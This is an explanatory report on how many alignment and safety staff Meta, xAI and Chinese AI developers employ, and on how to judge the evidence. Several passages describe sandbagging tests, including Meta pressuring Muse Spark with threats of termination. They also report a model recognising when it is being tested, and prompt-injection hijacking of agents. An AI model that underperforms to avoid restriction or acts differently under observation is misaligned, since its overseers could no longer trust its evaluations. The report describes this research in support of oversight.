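# Alignment and Safety Staffing at Meta, xAI and Chinese Frontier Developers

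## What counts as alignment staff, and what evidence can outsiders use?

Safety staff are the people an AI company employs to keep its systems from doing harm. Alignment staff are a small group among them, the researchers and engineers who try to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it could get away with not doing so. Outsiders treat the number of alignment staff as a rough gauge of how much a company cares about the problem because hiring, unlike a pledge, costs money. The number matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability.

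Hardly any frontier developer publishes its alignment headcount. Outside estimates have concentrated on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, which uses publications as a proxy for effort, covers only those three. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. The table has no row for xAI or any Chinese developer. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and concluded that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

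We cover eight developers outside that well-studied trio. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and now builds its most capable models, such as Muse Spark, in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 reasoning model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, does its model research in a division called Seed. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi chatbot. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models as well as companion apps.

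Some of these companies run huge consumer platforms and employed many content moderators long before they had a chatbot. Others are young laboratories that mainly develop models. A headcount of "safety staff" therefore means something quite different at ByteDance than at DeepSeek.

### Five kinds of work that share a name

Testing for sandbagging is one example of alignment work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines sandbagging as a model performing below its abilities on an evaluation, perhaps to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. To test for it, a researcher gives a model a set of hard problems and records the score, then gives it the same problems with a document implying that a high score will lead the company to restrict the model. If the score drops in the second run, the model has probably misled the people who oversee it, and the researcher can start looking for the training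 that produced the behavior.

Frontier safety is work on severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks and loss of human control. In a typical task, the uplift study, staff recruit volunteers without laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and compare how far each group gets with a task such as planning difficult virology work. The gap between the groups measures how much the model helps. The same teams usually maintain the company's safety framework, a published document that states which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Frontier safety overlaps with alignment, which also covers loss of control, but most frontier safety tests concern people misusing the model, while alignment researchers worry about what the model itself might do.

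Responsible AI was the usual corporate label before about 2023. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an umbrella term for research and practice built around principles such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Someone in this line of work might check whether a photo-captioning feature makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces.

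Trust and safety staff fight abuse, illegal content and harm to users on a platform or product. One of their oldest tasks is filtering images of child sexual abuse. Software turns each uploaded picture into a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that survives resizing and small edits, and compares it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. Kelley and colleagues put the number of reports sent to the American clearinghouse for such material at more than 20 million in 2024. This work needs engineers, investigators and lawyers, but they don't need to understand a language model's goals.

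In China, content safety means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, calls China's interim measures of August 2023 the world's first binding rules on generative AI, and notes that they come with mandatory algorithm registration and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Before launch, a content safety worker might ask a chatbot hundreds of questions on forbidden political subjects and check that it declines to answer. Because the law requires this before a model is offered to the public, a Chinese developer with a public chatbot almost certainly employs people to do it. Their presence is almost no evidence of whether the developer also employs alignment researchers.

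Job labels often don't match the work people do, and someone on an "alignment" team may be training a chatbot to be more polite. *Positive Alignment* (2026) has a table of what it calls safety alignment, which includes deceptive models and interpretability research along with terrorist content, hard filters and legal review. Kelley and colleagues place work on sycophancy and on models that misinterpret their goals under responsible AI, though many researchers would call both alignment. "Alignment" can also mean alignment with one user or with society at large, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* objects that a term coined for one hard problem (building a system that people can trust with real power) now covers several looser things. Security staff, who protect models against theft and tampering, are also hard to distinguish from safety staff,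 because policymakers and engineers use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025).

### Dedicated staff, embedded staff and an invented company

Dedicated staff work mainly on safety and belong to a safety team, while embedded staff do safety work inside product or model-training teams. Much of the work can be done by embedded staff. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes protections at every stage, from filtering training data, through safety-focused training, to guardrails in the finished product. The engineer who filters the data may well belong to the data team and appear on no list of safety researchers.

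An invented company makes the effect on the numbers plain. Suppose it has 2,000 employees, offers a chatbot to the public in China and also runs a video app. Its dedicated staff look like this:

| Kind of work | Dedicated staff | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier safety | 12 | 15 |
| Responsible AI | 10 | 25 |
| Trust and safety | 55 | 80 |
| Content safety | 120 | 200 |

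Suppose a researcher who left a company in frustration tells a reporter that three people there worked on safety. A policy manager, asked at a conference about catastrophic risk, says fifteen, and the press office announces a safety workforce of 200, a tenth of the company. The largest figure is 67 times the smallest, but all three can be honest because they count different kinds of work as safety.

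Leaving out embedded staff distorts the alignment figure most, because it is the smallest. If 40 engineers in post-training, where developers refine a model's behaviour after its initial training, each spend a quarter of their week on safety, they add ten full-time equivalents and raise the total only from 200 to 210. But if half of that time goes on alignment, the alignment figure rises from 3 to 8.

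### What each kind of evidence is worth

How far to trust a staffing figure depends on whether the person who gave it could see the staff list and what they stood to lose by getting it wrong. Very little public evidence is strong on both.

Companies know how many people they have working on safety but prefer not to say. In its April 2026 account of how it tests models, Meta discusses chemical and biological threats, loss of control, child safety and ideological balance, but gives no staff figure for any of them. Such a statement is good evidence that the company does some work in each area, since a false claim would expose it to lawsuits and embarrassment. Company statements are weak evidence of headcount, even when they include a number, unless the company also says which jobs it counted.

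Securities filings carry more legal risk for those who sign them. SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public share offering, on 20 May 2026. US disclosure rules require a company to describe its workforce, including total headcount, where that matters to investors, but they do not require a count of safety staff. Filings are therefore strong evidence for what they contain, but they usually omit the number of safety staff. Private companies do not file them.

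Former staff can supply the missing headcount, often anonymously. In the best-known example, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) reports that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Insiders can easily count a small team, so they are the best available source for small numbers. They are less reliable on large teams and on work done in other parts of the company. The same article mentions hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's answers and separate safety teams at the social network X, none of whom are included in the xAI figure. Readers also can't judge whether an anonymous source holds a grudge. Such accounts are fair evidence, and stronger when several people who worked in different parts of the company agree.

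Court complaints give outsiders dated claims from a named person. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in a California state court in June 2026. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, he claims that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) adds that he feared Grok would spread information about weapons of mass destruction, and that neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented. Kim now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), so he has a public position to defend as well as a case to win. His lawyers wrote the complaint to persuade, and the company has yet to contest it at trial. The complaint is fair evidence about events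 he witnessed but poor evidence of how many safety staff xAI employed, and its concerns cover both responsible AI and frontier safety.

Organisation charts and reorganisation memos show that a team exists, who leads it and who that person reports to. They seldom show its size, and they go out of date quickly. In late June 2026 Meta hired a group of specialists from the start-up Virtue AI, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, and the Korean reporter 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, both report that they were gone about three months later. Meta's spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said that safety and alignment work at its Superintelligence Labs continued. Because staffing can change this quickly, any headcount needs a date.

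Job advertisements are public and plentiful but easy to misread. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, warn that postings reflect the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has, so a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One listing may lead to one hire, ten, or none. Advertisements are better evidence of the duties a job involves. Siddiqui and colleagues found that when xAI advertised for technical staff focused on safety after a scandal over sexualised images, the listed responsibilities included building models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, which is trust and safety work by the definitions above.

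The names on a company's alignment papers give a rough minimum for the number of people who have done such work there. They can overstate current staff because they include interns and university partners, and because people leave after publication. They can also understate it, because a company may not let its safety staff publish or a search may miss their papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 383 corporate papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, but noted that the sample probably understates companies' research because it left out papers posted only on Meta's own website. A comparison of Meta with its rivals based on this count would therefore reflect differences in how papers were collected as well as differences between the companies.

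Estimates such as McAleese's mix several of these sources. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, not the 30 he estimated, and McAleese conceded that he could be missing large numbers of staff who work on safety some of the time. His figures are useful for orders of magnitude, but they are not precise enough to distinguish a team of 5 from a team of 10.

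### When silence counts

A search for a company's alignment team often finds no papers, named team lead or job advertisement. How strongly this suggests that there is no team depends on how visible one would be if it existed. If an outsider initially gives the company a 50% chance of having an alignment team, and such a team would leave a public trace 40% of the time, finding no trace lowers the probability only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1), or about 38%. If a team would leave a trace 95% of the time, finding none lowers the probability to about 5%.

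Past outside counts give reason to expect that new ones will miss people, especially on small teams at secretive companies. One reader of McAleese's analysis noticed that his estimates for past years had risen when he revised them, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and that, in his new model, each one has its present size from the year it was founded, which inflates the estimates for past years. The exchange did not settle how large the undercount is.

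The second case is more likely if a developer releases long technical reports, credits its staff by name and writes freely about everything except alignment. It is also more likely if a team once had known members, all of them have left and nobody has publicly taken over their work. The search also has to be good enough, which for a Chinese developer means searching in Chinese, where one word, 安全, covers both safety and security.

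Several empty searches are not always stronger evidence than one. A company that discloses little in general will have no team page, few signed papers and vague job advertisements, so treating these as three separate findings would exaggerate the case. Reputation can mislead in a similar way. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports a ranking common in its author's social circle, with Anthropic at the top and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba at the bottom, but checks it only for companies in the upper half. The low rankings may reflect what those companies do, or only how little of their work people in that circle have read.

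## What was Meta's Responsible AI team, and why was it dissolved in 2023?

Much of Meta's reputation on AI safety comes from its decision in November 2023 to split up its Responsible AI team, a group of about 25 people, and move most of them into the division that built its generative AI products. The team had worked mostly on bias, privacy and transparency in the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, although commentators often describe it as Meta's alignment team. It had been shrinking for some time before the breakup.

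### From five people to a department

Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, set up the Responsible AI team after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had taken personal data from tens of millions of Americans' accounts. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) is the fullest account of the team's early years and draws on interviews with its founder, several executives, and current and former employees. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to examine how the company's algorithms were affecting society. Quiñonero Candela had run the group that put machine learning into Facebook's advertising, news feed and other products. In April 2018 he started the Society and AI Lab (SAIL) with five people.

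The lab had large ambitions at first. One proposal was to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them by default. Members also hoped that SAIL would write guidelines for product teams and eventually stop AI projects that broke them. Former employees told Hao it was hard to get money for work that did nothing for the company's growth, and many of the ideas were never carried out.

The lab's scope narrowed that autumn. In August 2018 President Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook and its rivals of suppressing conservative views. On 20 September Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the lab opened and asked what he had learned about bias in AI. Bias then became the team's top priority, and money and staff went to it. Hao argues that the company favoured bias work because progress on it would head off regulation and political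 attacks, while serious work on misinformation or polarisation would have reduced the time people spent on Facebook. The company rejects that account of its motives. The change of scope is harder to dispute, since the team's engineering director told Hao that the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the bias work.

In 2020 SAIL merged with a data privacy team, and the combined group became Responsible AI. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* dates the team to 2019, while Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* starts its account in 2020.

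### What the team did all day

Its best-known product was Fairness Flow, which grew out of a tool that Isabel Kloumann, one of the five founding members, had brought with her. Fairness Flow lets engineers measure how accurate a model is for different groups of people. For example, a speech-recognition system might get 95% of words right for speakers with one accent and 88% for speakers with another. That system fails if fairness means equal accuracy but passes if it means at least 85% accuracy for everyone. The team's guidelines offered four definitions of fairness and advised engineers on which to use.

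In June 2021 Facebook (2021) grouped its responsible AI work under five "pillars": privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. These covered the whole company, and the Responsible AI team did only part of the work. Facebook credited the team with a scheme for rating each product's progress on fairness, a standard way of documenting models, an early version of an AI impact assessment, and Fairness Flow. The robustness and safety pillar, which sounds closest to alignment, mostly concerned attacks and declining accuracy. Facebook's example was an AI Red Team that tried to defeat the models the company used to enforce its content rules.

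By the start of 2023 the work had moved closer to legal compliance. Esteban Arcaute, the team's director, signed Meta's January review of the previous year (Meta, 2023) along with a company lawyer, a policy director and a research manager. One of the main items in the review was a system for distributing housing advertisements more evenly, which Meta built as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice. The system compares the age, gender and estimated race of the people who saw an advertisement with the make-up of the audience the advertiser had selected. If the gap is wide, it adjusts delivery to narrow it.

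The team could write guidelines but had little power to enforce them. Hao reported that in 2021 no team working directly on the news feed, advertising or other products had to use Fairness Flow. According to the Responsible AI team's documentation, a fair detector should flag more posts by conservatives if they posted more misinformation than liberals. But staff under Joel Kaplan, the head of global public policy, objected when a model affected conservatives more. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff had once blocked a medical misinformation detector for this reason. Kaplan's spokesperson denied any such pattern. Many of the disputes took place before the company adopted Fairness Flow.

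### Reorganisations and layoffs, 2022 to 2023

*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* reports that Quiñonero Candela left in 2021. On 2 June 2022 Meta (2022) announced that it was breaking up its central AI organisation and moving most of the teams into product groups. Andrew Bosworth, who had succeeded Schroepfer as chief technology officer, argued that the central structure had made it hard to build AI deeply into products. Responsible AI went to Social Impact, which worked mainly on tools that help nonprofits use Meta's platforms. Bosworth gave no separate reason for that move. Jerome Pesenti, who had led the AI organisation, left the same month.

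Three months later Meta closed Responsible Innovation, a different team with a similar name. Margaret Stewart, a company vice president, had founded it in 2018 to help product designers spot possible harms early. Stewart (2021), in *Breadth & depth*, compared the team to a family doctor who looks at the whole patient and refers particular problems to specialists, who at Meta included the people working on responsible uses of AI. Its staff had backgrounds in fields such as anthropology, ethics and civil rights. The team's remit covered anything Meta built, not just AI.

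*Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the team had around two dozen members and that Meta would reassign most of them, without guaranteeing everyone a job. Meta spokesman Eric Porterfield argued that the company could use its resources better on teams devoted to particular issues, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*. He also told CNET that Meta had more people doing this work inside product teams than two years earlier, in a statement reproduced in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. He gave no numbers, so outsiders could not check the claim.

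In March 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) surveyed such cuts across the industry, and Meta again described its own changes as reassignment. The company told Bove that most of the Responsible Innovation staff still worked there and that Responsible AI now worked more closely with product designers. Arcaute said responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta".

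People inside the team saw it differently. Layoffs earlier in 2023 had left Responsible AI "a shell of a team", according to a Business Insider report that IBTimes UK summarises. The same report described a group with little control over its own actions, whose projects went through long negotiations before anyone could carry them out. Benzinga, also relaying Business Insider, gives the only headcounts for the team's later years:

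| Date | Team | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Society and AI Lab | 5 | Hao |
| 2020 | Responsible AI | 30 | Business Insider, via Benzinga |
| Peak, date not given | Responsible AI | Nearly 40 | Business Insider, via Benzinga |
| September 2022 | Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Wall Street Journal, via Taylor |
| Autumn 2023 | Responsible AI | About 25 | Business Insider, via Benzinga |

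The Responsible AI figures are second-hand, and Benzinga produced its article partly with AI tools, so they may be inaccurate. If they are roughly right, the team lost more than a third of its people before the break-up. One insider described its remaining purpose as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti, speaking on the record, said that the shift to compliance had begun in 2022 under Arcaute and that he found it reasonable, though not everyone had welcomed it.

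### The break-up

On 18 November 2023, The Information, a technology news site, cited an internal post in reporting that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team. Meta confirmed the move the same day, but said the team's members would join other groups and continue working to prevent harm from AI (Reuters, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*).

Most of the team went to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to build products that produce text and images. The others joined AI infrastructure, which Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) describes as the unit working on the systems and tools needed to develop and run AI products. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the company would "continue to prioritize and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the staff would keep supporting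 responsible AI work across Meta. According to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*, he said the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs".

The evidence that Meta dissolved the team is strong, because a reporter saw an internal document and the company confirmed the main facts. The evidence about Meta's motive is weaker. The explanation that it wanted to put more resources into generative AI comes from The Information's report, and Carvill's phrase about scaling is vague. Neither Meta nor the reports by Reuters, Verdict and The Decoder gave the number of people who moved to each group, and there is no published figure for how many of them still worked on responsible AI afterwards.

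Three weeks before the team was dissolved, Meta had named it as one of its investments in safety. On 27 October, ahead of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the leading AI companies published their safety policies at the British government's request (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). Meta's policy said that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" (Meta, 2023). That sentence may have been written without knowledge that the team would be dissolved, but it was out of date within a month.

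### Why people remember it as an alignment team

News coverage made it easy to conclude, mistakenly, that Meta had dismissed the people working on the risks of the most powerful AI models. Governments had just discussed those risks at the Bletchley summit. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023), a copy of a CNBC story, called the group "the team dedicated to regulating the safety of its artificial intelligence ventures". It also mentioned the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formed that July to set safety standards for advanced AI. Verdict said the team's main job was to prevent any harm from Meta's AI.

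Meta's own policy for the summit suggests otherwise. It described the Responsible AI team's subjects as "privacy, fairness, accountability, and transparency", and in the same sentence credited a different group, the Fundamental AI Research lab, with a decade of work on safer AI systems. It also described frontier safety tests of whether Llama 2, the language model Meta had released that summer, could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta attributed its testing of the model to employees, contractors and outside vendors, without mentioning the Responsible AI team.

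Some of the team's members may still have contributed to work that today's researchers would call alignment. Meta used the phrase "safety alignment" for training Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but did not say which teams took part. SAIL's original subject was also arguably close to an alignment problem. Facebook trained its ranking models to maximise engagement, and the models learned that outrage holds attention, which is a familiar way for a system to meet its target while causing unintended harm. But Hao found that neither SAIL nor Responsible AI ever had a mandate to change the recommendation systems for this reason. The models were also doing much of what the company rewarded, so the fault lay at least as much in the goal Facebook chose as in how the models pursued it.

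The figure of 25 people for 2023 and McAleese's estimate of five for 2025 cover mostly different jobs. Treating both as counts of alignment staff would wrongly suggest that Meta lost four-fifths of its alignment researchers in two years.

### Two readings of the reorganisation

Critics say Meta removed an internal check on its products when it was in a hurry to release them. Alan Pelz-Sharpe, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, argued that without strong policing "the rush to profit will always win out", because making AI systems truly safe takes too much time and money. This criticism holds only if the team had been able to act as a check and its members lost that ability when they moved.

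The first condition looks doubtful. Product teams could ignore Fairness Flow, and according to Business Insider, the team had little say even over its own projects. If Meta weakened a check, it probably did so mostly in 2022 and early 2023, when it moved the team to Social Impact, shifted its focus to compliance and laid off staff. The second condition depends on what people did in their new jobs, which press reports from the week of the move could not cover.

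According to Meta, the risks had moved to generative AI and the specialists moved with them. Kashyap Kompella, another analyst TechTarget interviewed, saw some sense in putting ethics staff closer to engineers, since each side would learn the other's goals and constraints. He also thought companies still needed separate oversight of legal and compliance risk. Meta's explanation holds only if the reassigned staff kept spending much of their time on responsible AI, under managers who would let their findings delay or change a product. It also requires that someone kept monitoring advertising and feed ranking, where much of the fairness work had been done and which the generative AI group did not run. Carvill's promise of support for "cross-Meta efforts" covers this last point only in general terms.

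Meta's statement that the staff would continue to support responsible AI could be true whether they did a lot of that work or very little. If all 25 people moved and each kept half the week for responsible AI, the dedicated headcount would fall from 25 to zero, but Meta would still have the equivalent of 12 or 13 full-time staff on the work. If each kept only half a day a week, it would have the equivalent of two or three.

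Michael Bennett, who led responsible AI work at Northeastern University, suggested two other possible motives to TechTarget. He said the team may not have contributed enough to revenue. He also thought Meta might expect new AI laws within a year and want people who could ensure compliance more than it wanted in-house ethicists. The compliance motive would fit the team's direction since 2022, and it doesn't require that Meta acted in bad faith or believed product teams do the work better.

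Hao asked Schroepfer, Meta's former chief technology officer, why he had created a central Responsible AI team instead of telling existing teams to do the work. He replied that product teams take on more as a field matures, "but the central team is still needed" to keep up with the latest research. His answer is awkward for Meta, which no longer had a central team two and a half years later.

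## Who works on alignment and safety at Meta now?

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) has a team with "alignment" in its name. Documents from 2026 link three named people to that work. Meta has not published the team's size, and McAleese's figure of five technical safety researchers is a guess from 2025.

### Security specialists in the Llama years

For about a year and a half after Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, its main models were the Llama family. The clearest public evidence of safety staff from that period is a set of papers on computer security. In December 2023 Meta researchers released Purple Llama CyberSecEval, a benchmark that measures how often a language model writes insecure code. ("Purple" is security slang for combining attackers, the red team, with defenders, the blue team.) In one kind of test, the model continues a fragment of open-source code, and the testers check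 the new lines for known types of flaw. A second version followed in April 2024 with a wider range of cybersecurity tests.

The bibliography of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the full author lists for both papers. The first has 21 authors and the second has 13. Ten people worked on both, so the two papers name 24 people. In 2025 another group of 13 released Prompt Siren, a workbench for testing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to get an AI agent to obey them. Two of the 13 had worked on CyberSecEval and are already counted, so the total is 35.

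That total covers two years of work and includes authors who had other jobs, so it isn't the size of any team. Florian Tramèr, who worked on Prompt Siren, is a professor at ETH Zurich. Gabriel Synnaeve, who worked on the first CyberSecEval paper, was best known at Meta for building models that write code. The ten people listed on both CyberSecEval papers are a better guess at the core of the security group in early 2024.

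The 35 names are also weak evidence of who works on alignment. CyberSecEval tests whether a model produces dangerous code, and Prompt Siren tests whether an outsider can hijack it. Both lists omit the people who trained Llama to refuse harmful requests, unless they also worked on these projects.

### A new division and a safety lead from Scale AI

On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI businesses and projects under the new Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that he had made Alexandr Wang the company's first chief AI officer. Wang founded Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, in 2016 as a 19-year-old student, according to his page on Meta's website, *Alexandr Wang*.

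Summer Yue followed him from Scale AI within days. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, reported on 8 July that she was joining to work on alignment and safety and had earlier spent six years at Google DeepMind. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* says she had been vice president of research and director of safety and standards at Scale AI, and describes her as a director at Meta's new division. Neither is a strong source, but Meta later put her name and email address on its safety reports, which confirms her role in the work.

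### What the cuts of October 2025 touched

Meta made two rounds of job cuts in the same week of October 2025, and people often confuse them. One affected AI research and engineering, and the other affected staff who reviewed products for legal and social risks.

The larger round came on 22 October, when Meta told staff that it was cutting about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) relied on an internal memo, and Meta confirmed the cuts the same day, according to AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). The cuts affected the Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), AI product teams and AI infrastructure. Meta spared TBD Lab, a newer group that works on its large language models and includes many of the expensive researchers it had just recruited. Wang wrote in the memo, quoted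 by Fortune (2025), that with fewer people, "each person will be more load-bearing and have more scope and impact".

None of these reports gives the number of safety staff among the 600. But the cuts fell on FAIR, which Meta had praised for its safety research in 2023, and on the likely successors of the two groups that absorbed the Responsible AI team that November. Some of the team's former members probably lost their jobs, but this is unconfirmed, and many may have left or changed roles during the two years of reorganisations before the cuts.

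Meta was already automating risk reviews in the spring, before the cuts to risk reviewers. For years, reviewers had checked new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before release for whether they could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading content. On 31 May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an article by the American broadcaster NPR, reported that Meta was handing most of this work to software. According to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments*, the internal documents NPR saw described automating up to 90% of assessments, in areas including AI safety and risks to young people.

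Risk assessors previously had to approve a feature before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and instantly receives a decision that lists the risks and the requirements the feature has to meet. The team then checks its own compliance. People still review some projects by hand, such as those that involve new risks or where the product team asks for more feedback, according to WYSU (2025), a public radio station that carried the NPR report. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human experts for "novel and complex issues".

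Then, on 23 October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that technology could now handle routine work, and that Meta did not say how many jobs it cut. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number above 100. It also suggests that these teams were responsible for Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, under which the company paid $5 billion and accepted independent privacy audits every other year until 2039. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists programme managers for product risk and a shared services team among those affected, which fits that reading.

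These were mostly privacy and compliance jobs, closest to what this field calls responsible AI. Only CPO Magazine counts AI safety staff among the people laid off, and it dates Protti's memo to 29 October, six days after Shibu described it, so the claim needs better support. Even if the claim is right, "AI safety" in a product review probably meant checking what a chatbot might say to a teenager. Losing those staff would matter for users but would not change the number of alignment researchers.

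### The team behind the Muse reports

The best evidence of a current alignment group comes from the safety reports that Meta now publishes with its models. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is more than 150 pages long and covers the first model in the Muse family, which succeeded Llama. Its title page lists two teams instead of individual authors, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team". Yue is the report's contact.

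The team's name covers three jobs. Preparedness is Meta's term for frontier safety testing, red teaming means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses, and the third job is alignment. Even an official headcount for the team would therefore overstate the number of alignment researchers.

It is also unclear whether Meta runs this work as one team or several. Felix Binder, a researcher with a background in cognitive science, writes that he works on "the alignment team" at Superintelligence Labs, which suggests that alignment is at least partly a separate group. His profile at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, lists his stream as "MSL Deep Alignment". Binder studies the psychology and character of models. He wants to influence a model's values early in training, so that they survive the later stages in which developers reward it for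 completing tasks. This is alignment work in the strict sense. He also contributed to the part of the April report on open-ended model behaviour.

Meta's staff also test models for sandbagging. In one test, they gave Muse Spark biology and chemistry questions after telling it that it was in a safety evaluation. They used three levels of pressure. At the harshest, the instructions claimed that Meta had terminated earlier models for showing dangerous expertise and that Muse Spark's answers would decide whether it continued. The testers looked for signs that it was holding back, including in its written reasoning, and did not find enough to conclude that it did so of its own accord. Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make such an evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

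Other chapters describe different jobs. The chemical and biological chapter covers frontier safety work. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out an attack, so staff built and tested refusals before release. The content safety chapter describes checking the Meta AI assistant against the company's content rules in many languages, which is closer to trust and safety.

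By July the alignment part had grown. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta added an automated alignment assessment, a test of how the model behaves when its guiding principles conflict, and interviews in which the model comments on its own training. Copies of the model did some of this work, including summarising the model's reflections on real conversations. Such automation lets a small team publish a great deal, so the added tests don't necessarily mean that more people work on alignment.

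Outsiders contributed as well. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, examined the first Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. Meta also hired consultants with long experience in biodefence. Zuckerberg wrote in a post on 15 September 2026 that Superintelligence Labs already used independent evaluators in several areas. Estimating the size of the team from the length of its reports would therefore count some work done by people outside Meta.

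Still, three people could hardly have produced the April report, which covers seven broad areas: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, loss of control, jailbreaks, attacks on agents, model behaviour and content safety. If each area needed two or three full-time staff, the total would be 14 to 21. Only loss of control and model behaviour are mainly alignment work, and they would account for four to six people. That range includes McAleese's guess of five but doesn't confirm it, because the staffing per area is an assumption. Meta could have put one person on one area and ten on another.

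### Who is in charge

In April Meta named the chief AI officer, Wang, and an unnamed "Director of Alignment and Risk" as the key decision-makers on whether Muse Spark had crossed a risk threshold. Yue is the most likely director, since she was the contact for the report and IQ.wiki calls her a director, but that is an inference.

Her position since then is less certain. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026), which covers a variant of the same model, lists Nathaniel Li and Yue as contacts. The 9 July report on Muse Spark 1.1 lists only Li, and its short governance section mentions neither the director nor the chief AI officer. Yue may have left the team or taken another job at Meta, or Li may simply have run the later evaluation. No press coverage mentions her leaving.

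Li seems to be the same Li who helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work that Meta uses in its biological risk assessments. If so, the person now responsible for the team's reports has a background in frontier safety.

### Arrivals and departures in 2026

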